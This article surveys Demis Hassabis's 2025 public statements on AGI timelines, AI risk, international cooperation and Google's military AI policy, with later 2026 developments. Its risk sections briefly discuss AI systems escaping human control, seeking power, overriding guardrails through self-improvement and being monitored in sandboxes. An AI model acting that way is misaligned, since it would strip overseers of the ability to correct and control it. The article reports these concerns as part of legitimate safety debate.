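# Demis Hassabis's 2025 public statements on AGI timelines, risk and international cooperation

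## Who Demis Hassabis is and where the 2025 statements were made

Demis Hassabis is a British computer scientist who co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind and ran it, under Google's ownership, throughout 2025. In interviews that year, he repeatedly said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine with the mental abilities of a human, was perhaps five to ten years away, that it carried serious dangers, and that countries would have to agree on rules for it. Few of the many people saying similar things at the time ran a company that was trying to build AGI.

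Hassabis studied computer science at Cambridge in the 1990s and later took a doctorate in neuroscience. He founded DeepMind in 2010 with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and Google bought it in 2014, as Gizmodo reported in *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. Google later merged its main AI teams into Google DeepMind, with Hassabis as chief executive. His best-known scientific work is AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the three-dimensional shape of proteins. Mapping one protein could take years in the laboratory, but DeepMind's model predicted 200 million structures in one year, according to CBS News' *What's next in artificial intelligence according to a tech visionary*. Hassabis and a DeepMind colleague, John Jumper, received a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold.

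Hassabis, who was chief executive of Google DeepMind in 2025, handed daily operations to Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, on 5 August 2026. Hassabis became chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and continued to lead Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Kavukcuoglu became a senior vice president, without the title of chief executive, and reports to Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*. In their messages to staff, *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, Pichai and Hassabis (2026) presented the change as a way to free Hassabis for the large questions about AGI, and Pichai said that Hassabis had already been spending much of his time "engaging externally". Nolan also reported two setbacks at Google: its next flagship model was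 months late, and Jumper had left for a rival, Anthropic.

### Two definitions of AGI

Interpreting Hassabis's AGI forecasts requires knowing how he defines AGI. In an April 2025 interview with TIME magazine, published as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* (Perrigo, 2025), he defined it as a system with "all the cognitive capabilities humans have". By this definition, a system that lacks even one of those capabilities is not AGI, however good it is at everything else.

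In 2025, Hassabis thought AI still lacked the ability to come up with worthwhile new ideas. His test is to give an AI system the information Einstein had in the 1900s and see whether it could have arrived at general relativity. He told Perrigo that AI would probably soon solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematics questions that each carry a million-dollar award. He thought this would not show that AI had the missing ability, because humans had posed the problem. In his view, an AGI would have to be able to think up a set of conjectures as interesting as those.

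Others in the industry define AGI by economic output, as OpenAI's charter does. Perrigo described their version to Hassabis as a system that does "economically valuable labor better or cheaper than a human". Hassabis welcomed the contrast and complained that people had watered down the term, some of them to raise money.

Suppose a company builds a system that keeps accounts, writes software and answers customers for less than people charge, but has never produced an original scientific idea. That system would be AGI by the economic definition but not by Hassabis's, under which AGI could still be years away. So when Perrigo cited the much shorter forecasts of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, Hassabis could reject their dates without expecting the AI of those years to be any weaker than they did. The difference in definitions probably explains some of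 the gap between the forecasts, though it is hard to say how much.

The economic definition is looser mainly because the people who use it tend to require only that a system can do most jobs. It can also be stricter, because much paid work is physical, and a system could have every human cognitive ability but no body to lay bricks with. If "economically valuable labor" covers every job, it also includes research like Einstein's.

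Hassabis kept fairly close to one definition of AGI. At a London briefing in March 2025, he described a system able to exhibit "all the complicated capabilities that humans can", as quoted from CNBC in The Decoder's *Google Deepmind CEO Demis Hassabis predicts first AGI systems within decade*. That version omits the word "cognitive", so it could be read literally to include manual skills, but it keeps "all". The following year, Kanchwala (2026) reported in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that he still required human-level cognition and still proposed the Einstein test.

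Journalists defined AGI less carefully. In February 2025, Axios described it as systems that do "a broad range of tasks faster and better than humans", which drops the "all" from Hassabis's definition and adds a requirement to outperform people. In April, CBS described it as an intellect "as versatile as a human but with superhuman speed and knowledge". Someone who saw Hassabis's estimate of five to ten years in one of these reports would have applied it to a somewhat different system from the one he meant.

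### The main appearances

Hassabis spoke in very different settings, which strongly influenced what he discussed. The first was a long conversation at DeepMind's London offices, which the Big Technology Podcast released on 22 January as *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis* (2025). Its host, Kantrowitz (2025), called Hassabis "refreshingly measured" about AGI and noted that he was quick to criticise people who hype the technology for business reasons. The March briefing was for the press, and The Asia Business Daily dated it to the 17th in *Hussabis, Google DeepMind CEO, "Human-level AI to emerge within 5-10 years"*.

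In the summer and autumn he mostly addressed broader audiences. At the SXSW London festival, he discussed topics ranging from protein folding to personal AI assistants, according to ClickZ's *Demis Hassabis on the Frontier of Intelligence*. PC Gamer's *DeepMind CEO makes big brain claims* mentioned his earlier career as a developer at the games studio Lionhead and criticized the session as too optimistic. In September he spoke with the investor David Friedberg at the All-In Summit, and The Singju Post published a transcript of the interview as *Demis Hassabis on AI Creativity and a Golden Age of Science*.

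| Date in 2025 | Venue | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | Big Technology podcast | The path to AGI, creativity and deception in AI systems, smart glasses, a virtual cell |
| 9–11 February | AI Action Summit, Paris | The AI race, international rules, open-source AI |
| 17 March | Press briefing, London | What current systems cannot yet do |
| April | TIME | Military use of AI, AGI and its risks, work and wealth |
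| 20 April | *60 Minutes*, CBS | Project Astra, AGI, medicine, dangers |
| 2 June | SXSW London, with Francine Lacqua of Bloomberg | AGI and its effects on science, work and society |
| June | WIRED | What the world might look like after AGI |
| July | Lex Fridman podcast | Simulating reality, physics, video games |
| September | All-In Summit | Creativity in AI, AI in science |
| 4 December | Axios AI+ Summit, with Mike Allen of Axios | DeepMind's research culture, the path to AGI |

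Two of these occasions need a fuller account, Paris because governments made a decision there about what Hassabis was asking for, and *60 Minutes* because he was speaking to a general television audience.

### Paris, February 2025

The AI Action Summit brought heads of government and technology executives to Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. Hassabis attended a side event there on 9 February and gave an interview to Axios during the summit week. His main point was that the more AI development turns into a race, the harder it becomes to keep the technology safe. He also said that rules would work only if most nations agreed to them.

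The summit then produced a declaration that 58 countries supported, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. According to Axios, critics had already faulted the text for containing no enforceable commitments, so signing would have obliged the two governments to do very little. They also have the most direct authority over Hassabis's company, since DeepMind has its headquarters in London and its parent company is American.

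The refusal may not have been a vote against safety rules in particular. Axios described the text as a communique on AI safety, but the declaration's title referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI, and a government could object to that agenda while still caring about dangerous systems. Vice President JD Vance made the American position clearer in his speech at the summit, where he warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off. Hassabis, by contrast, was worried that the rush to develop AI would compromise safety.

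Hassabis did not sound surprised. He told Axios that international agreement "seems to be very difficult for the world to do" and cited climate policy as a precedent: "There seems to be less cooperation. That doesn't bode well." He had no specific plan for doing better. This was in February, so by the time he called for shared rules later in the year, he had already seen a much weaker form of agreement fail to win American and British support.

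### *60 Minutes*, April 2025

CBS broadcast its segment on Hassabis on Sunday 20 April 2025 and repeated it on 3 August, according to the CBS episode guide. It ran for 14 minutes. The correspondent, Scott Pelley, who had interviewed Hassabis in the same room two years earlier, began by asking whether AI was now moving faster than Hassabis had imagined, according to the transcript that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted as *Artificial intelligence could end disease, lead to "radical abundance"*.

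The centrepiece was a test of Project Astra, a DeepMind assistant that sees through a camera and talks about what it sees. Only selected testers could use it at the time. Astra greeted Pelley by name and said, "It's nice to see you again". This version could remember key details from earlier conversations and the last ten minutes of the current one, according to 9to5Google's *Google DeepMind on what's next for Gemini, AGI, and AI self-awareness*. Pelley then showed Astra paintings chosen by the programme, which it identified and answered questions about. It also made up a story for Edward Hopper's *Automat*, in which a woman sits alone at a café table. In the story, she is called Eleanor, and on a chilly Tuesday evening she faces an uncertain future and has unfulfilled dreams. The programme also tried a prototype pair of glasses with the assistant built in.

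This was a fairly gentle test. CBS chose the pictures, which is some protection against a staged demonstration, but *Automat* is a famous painting, and a model trained on much of the internet has very likely met both the image and many descriptions of the woman as lonely. Viewers also saw only what the editors kept, so the segment doesn't show how often Astra got things wrong. Hassabis was blunt about the limits of such systems in the same broadcast. He said that they could not yet pose a really new question and that one could still think of them as "the average of all the human knowledge that's out there", which fits Astra's story about Eleanor rather well.

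The programme covered progress first, then benefits, then dangers. After Pelley's opening question, Hassabis described an "exponential curve of improvement", and the segment then covered Astra, DeepMind's attempts to have its Gemini model book tickets and shop online, robots, and whether machines might become self-aware. It then turned to the promise of designing drugs in months or weeks instead of years, and perhaps of ending disease. The dangers (harmful use by bad actors and systems escaping human control) came only near the end in both the written account by CBS News and the walk-through in VentureBeat's *Watch Google DeepMind CEO and AI Nobel winner Demis Hassabis* (2025), so a casual viewer could easily have taken them for a caveat.

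But CBS chose that order, so it is weak evidence of what Hassabis thought most important. In the TIME interview of the same month, Perrigo asked about the worst case right after the best case and kept pressing when the answer seemed too mild. When Perrigo asked what kept Hassabis up at night, he immediately named international standards and cooperation.

### Reading interviews as evidence

Nearly everything in the table is a spoken answer to a journalist's question, and most of it was shortened before it reached the public. Perrigo told readers that the TIME interview was "condensed and edited for clarity". Even the much longer *Transcript for Demis Hassabis* from the Lex Fridman Podcast comes with a warning that it may contain errors. Secondary accounts add their own opinions. TeamDay's summary of a conversation with Allen, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis with Axios' Mike Allen*, praises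 Hassabis for offering "no hype, just clinical assessment".

VentureBeat reported that Hassabis, when Pelley asked for a timeline, projected AGI "as soon as 2030". 9to5Google quoted the exchange at more length, showing that the year came from the question. Hassabis had given his usual five to ten years. Asked on the programme what things would look like in 2030, he described a system that understands its surroundings and is part of everyday life. VentureBeat's version isn't exactly false, since 2030 is five years after 2025, but it presents the early end of his range as his forecast. In the same month as the WIRED interview, Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, built a whole story on one remark about space travel from 2030 onwards.

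When he made these statements, Hassabis headed a company that competed with OpenAI and Anthropic, and he needed investors, recruits and the goodwill of governments. His remark that people bend the definition of AGI to raise money is fair, but it also applies to his own statements, because a demanding definition makes a later date look rigorous when it might otherwise look like falling behind. When Perrigo reminded him that Google had promised in 2014 to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands, and that DeepMind's AI was now on sale to armed forces, Hassabis denied having compromised and said the world had become more dangerous. He may well believe this, though one would expect a Google executive to say it either way.

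For these reasons, a remark deserves more weight when it does not obviously benefit Google, such as Hassabis's admission that current systems lack imagination, or when he repeated it in nearly the same words to unconnected interviewers. He used the phrase "five to ten years" in London in March, to TIME and CBS in April, and at SXSW London in June, so no single editor could have introduced it.

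## When AGI would arrive

In 2025, Hassabis usually forecast that AGI was five to ten years away, but he began the year with a shorter estimate. When Kantrowitz asked in January how long it would take, Hassabis said "probably a handful of years", according to the Big Technology Podcast transcript. Kantrowitz suggested a couple of years, and Hassabis settled on "probably three to five".

The evidence for what Hassabis said in Paris in February is second-hand. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, moderated a conversation there between him and Amodei. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, when she brought them together again at Davos in January 2026, she reminded Hassabis that he had given a 50% chance of AGI by the end of the decade. He didn't dispute it and said he was "still on the same kind of timeline".

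From March onwards, Hassabis mostly said AGI was five to ten years away. He repeated this estimate at the All-In Summit in September (transcript by The Singju Post, 2025) and on 4 December, as quoted in Axios' *Transformative AI is coming, and so are the risks*. Between March and December he also gave two estimates with probabilities, one to WIRED and one on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

| When and where in 2025 | Estimate | Calendar years |
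|---|---|---|
| January, Big Technology podcast | Three to five years | 2028 to 2030 |
| February, Paris | 50% by the end of the decade | Even odds by about 2030 |
| March, London; April, TIME and CBS | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| June, WIRED | "Maybe a 50 percent chance" within five to ten years | Even odds, 2030 to 2035 |
| July, Lex Fridman podcast | "Sort of 50% chance" in the next five years | Even odds by 2030 |
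| September, All-In Summit | Five to ten years | 2030 to 2035 |
| 4 December, Axios summit | Five to ten years | End of 2030 to end of 2035 |

Taken literally, some of these estimates contradict each other. Three to five years from January 2025 ends in January 2030, but five to ten years from March 2025 starts in March 2030. Hassabis was probably speaking loosely both times and had a date around 2030 in mind, because it is hard to believe that he learned something in those two months that ruled out his whole earlier range.

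The WIRED remark is less clear. A month later, Hassabis told Fridman that the odds of AGI by 2030 were even. The reading that fits best is that he wasn't sure when the odds would reach 50%, put that point somewhere between 2030 and 2035, and gave Fridman the early end of that range. If he instead told WIRED that there was a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, the two estimates together would leave no chance of it arriving between 2030 and 2035, which is absurd. If he meant a 50% chance of AGI arriving within that window, adding the 50% he gave Fridman for the years before it would make AGI certain by 2035.

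On the reading above, "five to ten years away" means that the chance of AGI by 2035 could be as low as one half, though most people who heard the phrase in April 2025 would have taken 2035 as something like a deadline. Right after giving Perrigo that range, Hassabis also said that he wouldn't be surprised by a shorter timeline, and that "it's like a probability distribution". The best single forecast to take from his 2025 statements is even odds of AGI by 2030 or a little later.

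### What Hassabis thought was missing

In January Hassabis said AI systems still lacked several things, including reasoning, hierarchical planning and long-term memory. For the rest of the year he repeatedly mentioned two others, consistency and the ability to invent.

He used "consistency" to mean that a system shouldn't be brilliant at one task and hopeless at a similar one. In September he dismissed rivals' talk of "PhD intelligences" as "nonsense". He said current systems had some abilities at that level but could still slip up on school maths or simple counting if someone phrased the question in a certain way. He told Fridman he would check for such gaps by running a system through tens of thousands of tasks that people can do, then giving a few hundred of the world's top experts a month or two to look for an obvious flaw. If they found none, he would be fairly confident that the system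 was general.

For invention, Hassabis wanted something more dramatic. His two examples were coming up with relativity, the subject of his Einstein test, and inventing a game as deep and elegant as Go. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a Go champion in 2016, found a famous new move but did not invent the game.

The difficulty of the relativity test depends heavily on the cut-off date, which Hassabis kept changing. He proposed 1900 to Fridman and asked for both special relativity, which Einstein published in 1905, and general relativity, which followed in 1915. In September he suggested 1901 and asked only for special relativity. By October 2026, the version Kanchwala reported had a cut-off of 1911 and asked for general relativity. Reaching general relativity is much easier from 1911 than from 1900, because by 1911 Einstein had published special relativity and the idea that gravity and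 acceleration are locally indistinguishable, from which he developed the general theory. A failure would be hard to interpret with any of these dates, because far less text exists from before 1911 than a modern model trains on. The system might fail because it had trained on too little physics.

Hassabis also had a more practical reason for caution. DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a system that improves algorithms, had found faster ways to multiply matrices, but it worked only when people gave it a narrow, well-specified goal. He thought an instruction like "make a better version of yourself" was far too vague for it. He called AlphaEvolve's kind of progress hill climbing, and doubted that such a system could have come up with the Transformer, the 2017 neural network design that underlies today's language models.

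The forecast therefore depended heavily on whether AGI needed another leap of that size. In July he called it "kind of 50/50" whether new ideas were necessary or scaling up existing methods would be enough, and said that DeepMind was putting about half its resources into new ideas. In September he said he would bet that one or two breakthroughs were missing, and that he expected them over the next five years or so. In December he made the same guess and gave the Transformer and AlphaGo as examples of breakthroughs that size. So he seems to have become somewhat more convinced that scaling alone would not be enough. Other things being equal, this should have pushed his date back, but he kept saying five to ten years, a range probably too wide to show the change.

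### Shorter and longer forecasts

Amodei made the most concrete argument for an earlier date. Minton Beddoes said he had predicted in Paris that a model would match people at everything by 2026 or 2027, and would rival Nobel laureates in a wide range of subjects. He described a loop in which models get good at coding and AI research, developers use them to build the next generation faster, and that generation is better still at both. At Davos he said that some of Anthropic's engineers no longer wrote code and only edited what the model produced. He granted that AI couldn't speed up every part of the loop, since making chips and training models take time, but he still found it very hard to see how the whole process could take longer than a few years.

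Hassabis answered that coding and mathematics are easier to automate because one can check the output. A chemist may have to make a compound to test a prediction about it, which takes time. He also thought coming up with the question was much harder than answering it. But he conceded that a self-improvement loop could speed up progress if it worked without a human in it. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether AI research is more like programming, where a machine can try thousands of variations and keep what works, or more like theoretical physics as Hassabis describes it.

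Hassabis's complaint that people were watering down the definition of AGI has little force against Amodei, whose Nobel laureate standard is very demanding. It applies better to Altman, given OpenAI's economic definition. According to Perrigo, Altman forecast AGI within Donald Trump's presidency, which means by January 2029. Altman's written position was vaguer. He wrote that OpenAI was "confident we know how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it" (quoted in Nolan, 2025, *Google DeepMind 145-page paper predicts AGI will match human skills by 2030*).

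Hassabis's co-founder Shane Legg had a shorter timeline. He had long given 2028 as his median, the year by which he thought AGI as likely as not. Legg co-wrote the long safety paper that Nolan was reporting on, in which he and his colleagues called powerful AI by 2030 "plausible" but said they were "highly uncertain" about timing. Hassabis and Legg had worked in the same laboratory for fifteen years, and their even-odds dates were still about two years apart. The gap is small for such a forecast, but it gives some idea of how much personal judgement is involved. The same week, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and the blogger Scott Alexander published a scenario in which AI passes human intelligence in 2027.

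Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of cognitive science at New York University, argued that AI based on large language models could not match human intelligence in every domain. According to Nolan, Marcus pointed to common sense and to people's ability to learn from a few examples. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, also argued in 2025 that scaling up language models would not produce human-level AI. Hassabis agreed that current systems had basic gaps, and by the autumn he doubted that scaling would close them. But he expected one or two discoveries to be enough, and expected them soon. It isn't clear how anyone could know in advance how many discoveries are needed.

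Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the nonprofit AI Now Institute, made the more basic objection that AGI was too loosely defined to evaluate rigorously. If so, Hassabis, Legg and Altman may be forecasting different events. Hassabis's combination of mass testing and expert scrutiny is a partial answer, though the experts would still have to agree on what counts as an obvious flaw.

### Predictions that came due

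Nobody can score the AGI forecasts yet, but Hassabis also made some smaller predictions in April 2025 that one can check.

One of Hassabis's predictions was that AI would soon solve a Millennium Prize problem. About 17 months later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow (Computational Complexity, 2026). On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's Claude model. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are distributed and is another of the seven prize problems (Yates, 2026, *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*).

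Alpöge's proof consists of 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Nobody has to understand the proof for the computer to check it, but someone has to confirm that the code proves the right theorem. The day after the release, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, certified that it does. The communities took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, where experts had already vetted it, and used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers written in different programming languages then accepted the proof.

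So Hassabis was right, although how much of the credit belongs to AI is debatable. Torres (2026) noted in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge spent months guiding Claude. Most of the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, by contrast, came from a single prompt each. Hassabis's caveat, that a human had posed the question, plainly applies to a conjecture from 1859. But posing and solving are harder to separate than he made it sound. Proving a hard theorem usually requires guessing many intermediate statements that nobody has written down before, and some of those guesses are good conjectures in their own right. If Claude supplied them, it was doing some of what Hassabis thought AI couldn't do. Mathematicians will need a while to find out, because there are millions of lines of code and no readable paper.

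Hassabis also predicted that coding assistants, "pretty good" in April 2025, would be "very good" by the following year. This was right and perhaps too cautious, given what Amodei said at Davos about engineers who had stopped writing code. But Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells a coding tool, Claude Code. Hassabis praised Claude Code in a January 2026 interview, though his praise is weaker evidence because Google has invested billions in Anthropic, as heise's *Google DeepMind CEO* pointed out. He had also told Perrigo that an automated researcher able to contribute meaningfully to AI research was "a few years away", and it is too early to judge that prediction.

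Hassabis predicted that robotics would have a breakthrough moment in the next couple of years, with demonstrations of machines that "can start really doing useful things", as CBS News quoted him. In September he described demonstrations from that summer in which a pair of robotic hands at a table followed spoken instructions, such as putting a yellow object into a red bucket. But he thought it was still "a little bit early" for robotics because the underlying models needed to be more reliable, according to The Singju Post's transcript. He again expected the breakthrough within a couple of years, so the prediction isn't due until 2027. It would be easy to meet, because it requires only demonstrations, which his own company could provide.

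### The 2026 revisions

In an interview that heise reported at the start of 2026, Hassabis repeated the forecast he had held for most of 2025, that AGI was five to ten years away. He said AI still lacked continual learning, more efficient use of context and long-term planning. He described current AI as having a "goldfish brain" because it could look something up, but the model didn't change and the knowledge was gone after the session. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, he gave a forecast of five to eight years, or 2031 to 2034.

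After that, his estimates shortened quickly. In April he called AGI within five years very likely, according to *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026), from the Chinese news outlet 澎湃新闻. In May he said it could arrive in four years or sooner, although he still broadly expected it around 2030 and saw 2029 as a possibility, according to Axios' *DeepMind CEO*. In June, at Stanford's business school, he said three to five years, give or take one. By October his estimate was two to three years, or late 2028 to late 2029, and he told the Wall Street Journal, "I'm updating nearer and nearer." Kanchwala cautioned that news outlets disagree about some of the earlier figures, so the exact path is uncertain, though the overall trend is clearly toward an earlier arrival.

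The dates Hassabis gave in October 2026 correct his April 2025 estimate if "five to ten years" is treated as a range that AGI should fall into, because they all come before that range begins. They are much easier to reconcile with his July 2025 estimate. Someone who gives even odds by 2030 already thinks that 2028 or 2029 is quite possible, and a year of faster progress than expected could easily make those the most likely dates. The October dates fit best with his January 2025 estimate of three to five years, which covers 2028 to 2030 and includes all of them, so Hassabis ended up roughly where he had started before he switched to the longer range.

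The reason he gave Axios in May was growing confidence that the industry had found the right technical path. He pointed to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, saying, "We can see agents really happening now". That is a sensible reason to move a date forward, but it doesn't account for the one or two missing breakthroughs he had mentioned in December 2025. Agents are mostly an advance in work he had called easier to automate. Either he now thought existing methods would go further than he had expected, or he thought the missing ideas were close.

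It is also a little suspicious that Hassabis's estimate moved so steadily in one direction. A forecaster who uses all the available evidence should sometimes move the date closer and sometimes further away. If Hassabis could tell that his estimate was getting "nearer and nearer", he had some reason to shorten it further straight away. He may also have wanted to alarm people. He told Axios that he had chosen some of his language that spring, such as "foothills of the singularity", to be "a little bit provocative", because he thought governments and economists weren't taking AGI seriously enough. A shorter timeline would have served the same purpose, though there is no sign that he chose his dates that way.

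## Misuse, loss of control and racing

When interviewers asked Hassabis in 2025 what could go wrong with AI, he usually named misuse and loss of control. People might use AI for harmful ends, or AI systems might act in ways their developers did not intend and could not stop. He called these "the two main buckets of risk" in his interview with Perrigo. He also worried about racing, because competition that rewards speed discourages care and makes both risks harder to manage.

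The DeepMind safety paper that Legg co-wrote in April 2025 divided the risks into four categories, compared with Hassabis's two. Nolan reported these as misuse, misalignment (systems developing harmful behaviour that nobody intended), mistakes (failures that result from flaws in design or training) and structural risks, which come from conflicting incentives between companies or countries and so include racing. Mistakes don't fit neatly into either of Hassabis's categories.

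### Cures, toxins and open weights

Hassabis argues that AI is open to misuse because its useful and harmful abilities are largely the same. A system that helps chemists find a cure has to be good at predicting what molecules do in the body. He told Perrigo that the same system, given the opposite goal, could find toxins. A developer can't leave the dangerous ability out without making the system much worse at finding cures. This seems right for general skills like chemistry and programming, but some dangerous knowledge is probably narrow enough to remove without losing much useful ability. The remaining option is to control access, so that scientists can use the system and "bad actors", who in his account range from individuals to rogue nations, cannot.

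A company that runs a model on its own servers can try to prevent misuse by refusing requests, looking for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. A company that releases an open-weight model gives up these controls, and it can't take the model back if someone later finds a dangerous use for it. Hassabis told Perrigo that open models such as DeepSeek and Llama were "pretty good", though not quite as good as the best closed ones, and that anyone could use them for anything.

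In February, Hassabis told Axios that Google was a "huge proponent" of open science and open source, and that publishing research clearly made progress faster. DeepMind had made AlphaFold available to scientists. But he also said that companies would build powerful agents because they were so useful, and that those agents would be more powerful in the wrong hands too. In July, he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that he had "not heard a clear solution" to giving good actors full access while keeping bad ones out.

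Hassabis suggested to Fridman that AI could be used to give early warning of biological or nuclear misuse. If the best closed models are ahead of the open ones, defenders have some time to prepare before everyone has the same abilities. But early warning works only if the monitoring AI is reliable, as Hassabis pointed out, so progress against misuse depends partly on progress on control.

In June Hassabis told CNN that he was more worried about misuse and missing guardrails than about job losses. A week earlier, Amodei had warned that AI could wipe out half of entry-level white-collar jobs. In *Google’s DeepMind CEO has two worries when it comes to AI*, Eadicicco and Stewart reported that Hassabis was calmer because new technology usually brings new and even better jobs, and because society could find a way to share the extra productivity. He added, "We'll see if that happens this time."

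The ranking is sensible if it is based on whether people can recover from a mistake. A government can respond to unemployment with benefits and retraining, but nobody can undo the deaths from an engineered disease. Hassabis's historical argument is weaker. The following month he told Fridman that AI would have perhaps ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. If so, workers would have much less time to move into new jobs than they had in the past, which makes that history a poor guide.

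### Guardrails on autonomous systems

Loss of control becomes more likely as people give AI systems more to do on their own. A person can read a chatbot's answer before acting on it, but someone who gives an agent a week's work sees only some of its steps and may not notice a bad one until the damage is done. Hassabis expected agents to spread anyway because they are more useful than chatbots.

Self-improvement makes the problem harder because if a system can change its own code or help train its successor, its developers' limits must still hold afterward. Hassabis told Perrigo that guardrails must be "not movable" by highly capable, self-improving systems, and called this an extremely difficult challenge. He also wanted people to be able to interpret what the systems were doing. This would help because a guardrail that holds during tests might fail later.

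On *60 Minutes*, Hassabis talked about giving AI systems values as well as limits, and compared this to teaching a child, according to VentureBeat. In December, on *Google DeepMind: The Podcast*, host Hannah Fry asked him whether people should be careful about letting AI agents evolve inside a simulated world. He agreed, but said such experiments could be run in "pretty safe sandboxes", cut off from outside networks if necessary, with other AI systems helping people monitor them. Events the following summer suggested that ordinary sandboxes were less safe than he had described.

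When Fridman asked whether misuse or loss of control worried him more, Hassabis said that they operated over different timescales and were equally important. He presumably meant that misuse would come first, since it requires only a capable tool and someone with a motive, while serious loss of control requires systems more autonomous than those of 2025.

### How large Hassabis thought the risk was

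Hassabis never put a number on the danger in these interviews. When Perrigo asked whether AI systems would seek power and escape human control by default, or whether this was a remote possibility, Hassabis said the risks were "unknown". He saw some evidence that control might be easier than the most pessimistic people expected, but thought there was "still significant risk". In July Fridman asked for his p(doom), the probability that civilisation destroys itself. Hassabis refused to give a number because it would imply a precision that nobody had, and said only that "it's definitely non-zero and it's probably non-negligible."

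In August 2025, PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* cited two other leading AI researchers, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as estimating a 10% or greater chance that advanced AI could cause human extinction. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with such risks, told Nolan that with advanced AI systems, we are "far closer to building them than to understanding how to control them". He called DeepMind's safety paper an admirable effort but thought much more was needed.

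Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long dismissed the idea that AI threatens human existence. Marcus's doubts about language models and Khlaaf's about the definition of AGI are more limited. If current methods can't produce human-level AI, a system that outwits everyone is a distant worry. But neither doubt is much reason to worry less about misuse, because someone can attack a hospital's computers without AGI.

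Hassabis took the disagreement among experts as a sign that nobody knew enough to quantify the risk, which is reasonable. He also told Perrigo that the right answer was "somewhere in the middle", which doesn't follow from their disagreement, since one side could be right. Even a middle estimate would not be very reassuring, since averaging a 10% chance of extinction with a zero chance gives 5%.

"Non-negligible" could describe a 1% risk or a 20% risk, so Hassabis's claim is hard to disprove. He was more specific about what to do, telling Fridman that as AGI came closer, there should probably be ten times as much effort to define and address the risks. As head of one of the largest AI laboratories, he could have provided part of that increase without waiting for anyone else.

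### The racing argument

Hassabis warned in Paris that a race makes AI harder to keep safe, and the reasoning is familiar from arms races. Suppose two companies are about equally good, and each could spend another two months testing its next model. If only one does, the other releases first and gets the customers, the publicity and perhaps the better recruits. Each may therefore skip the tests, even though each would prefer that both run them. Countries have a similar problem, which is why he told Axios that rules had to be international: "Otherwise you'll get nations competing."

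By December he was describing the race as having already happened. Fry reminded him that he had said he would have kept AI in the laboratory for longer and done more work like AlphaFold. Hassabis replied that the success of chatbots had created a "pretty crazy race condition" among companies and even nation-states, which made rigorous science harder. But he thought there had been gains too, because more money had come into the field and the public could try systems only a few months behind the best, which helped people and governments to understand what was coming.

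In the same interview he suggested that the market would discourage recklessness. Businesses that rent an AI agent will want to know its limits, so he expected "cowboy operations" to lose customers. This holds for harms to the customer, such as an agent deleting the company's files, but it doesn't help much with the dangers Hassabis worried about most, because most victims of an engineered disease would not be customers of the company whose model helped make it. He conceded that rogue nations and people building on open-source models would be very difficult to stop. In June 2026, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026), he was still warning of a "race to the bottom" among the top laboratories.

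### Google's part in the race

Hassabis was running one of the competitors, which is the obvious objection to his statements about racing. Two episodes in 2025 allow a comparison between those statements and what Google did.

On 4 February, days before Hassabis went to Paris, Google removed from its AI principles a promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance. This promise was separate from the one DeepMind had obtained when Google bought it. Pichai had published the principles in 2018, after employees protested against Google's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme. The forbidden uses included weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated international norms, as Data Center Dynamics reported. Hassabis defended the new version in a blog post with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president. They wrote that there was "a global competition taking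 place for AI leadership" and that democracies should lead it, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025).

The campaign group EPIC complained in *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) of vague language that could permit military uses. Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson's *Google has made a dangerous U-turn on military artificial intelligence* was harsher, as its title suggests.

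Hassabis gave Perrigo a fuller defence in April. He said that people could no longer take the victory of democratic values for granted, and that much of the technology was available to everyone through open models anyway. He said Google would concentrate on areas where it had special expertise, such as cyber defence and biosecurity, and called this work "a moral duty". He also said that the company's principles had not changed, because the benefits of any project still had to substantially outweigh the risk of harm.

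It's hard to agree that nothing had changed. A promise never to build weapons is different from a promise to weigh the benefits of building them, and the difference matters most when the pressure to build them is strong. His examples, cyber defence and biosecurity, don't explain the change, because neither is a weapon meant to injure people and the old wording would seem to have allowed both. Google was already selling services to Israel's military in 2024, while the promise was still in place. His argument from geopolitics is better, but it is an argument for racing. Someone can consistently think that a race is bad for everyone and that, since there is one, their own side should win it, but the trouble is that people on every side can think this.

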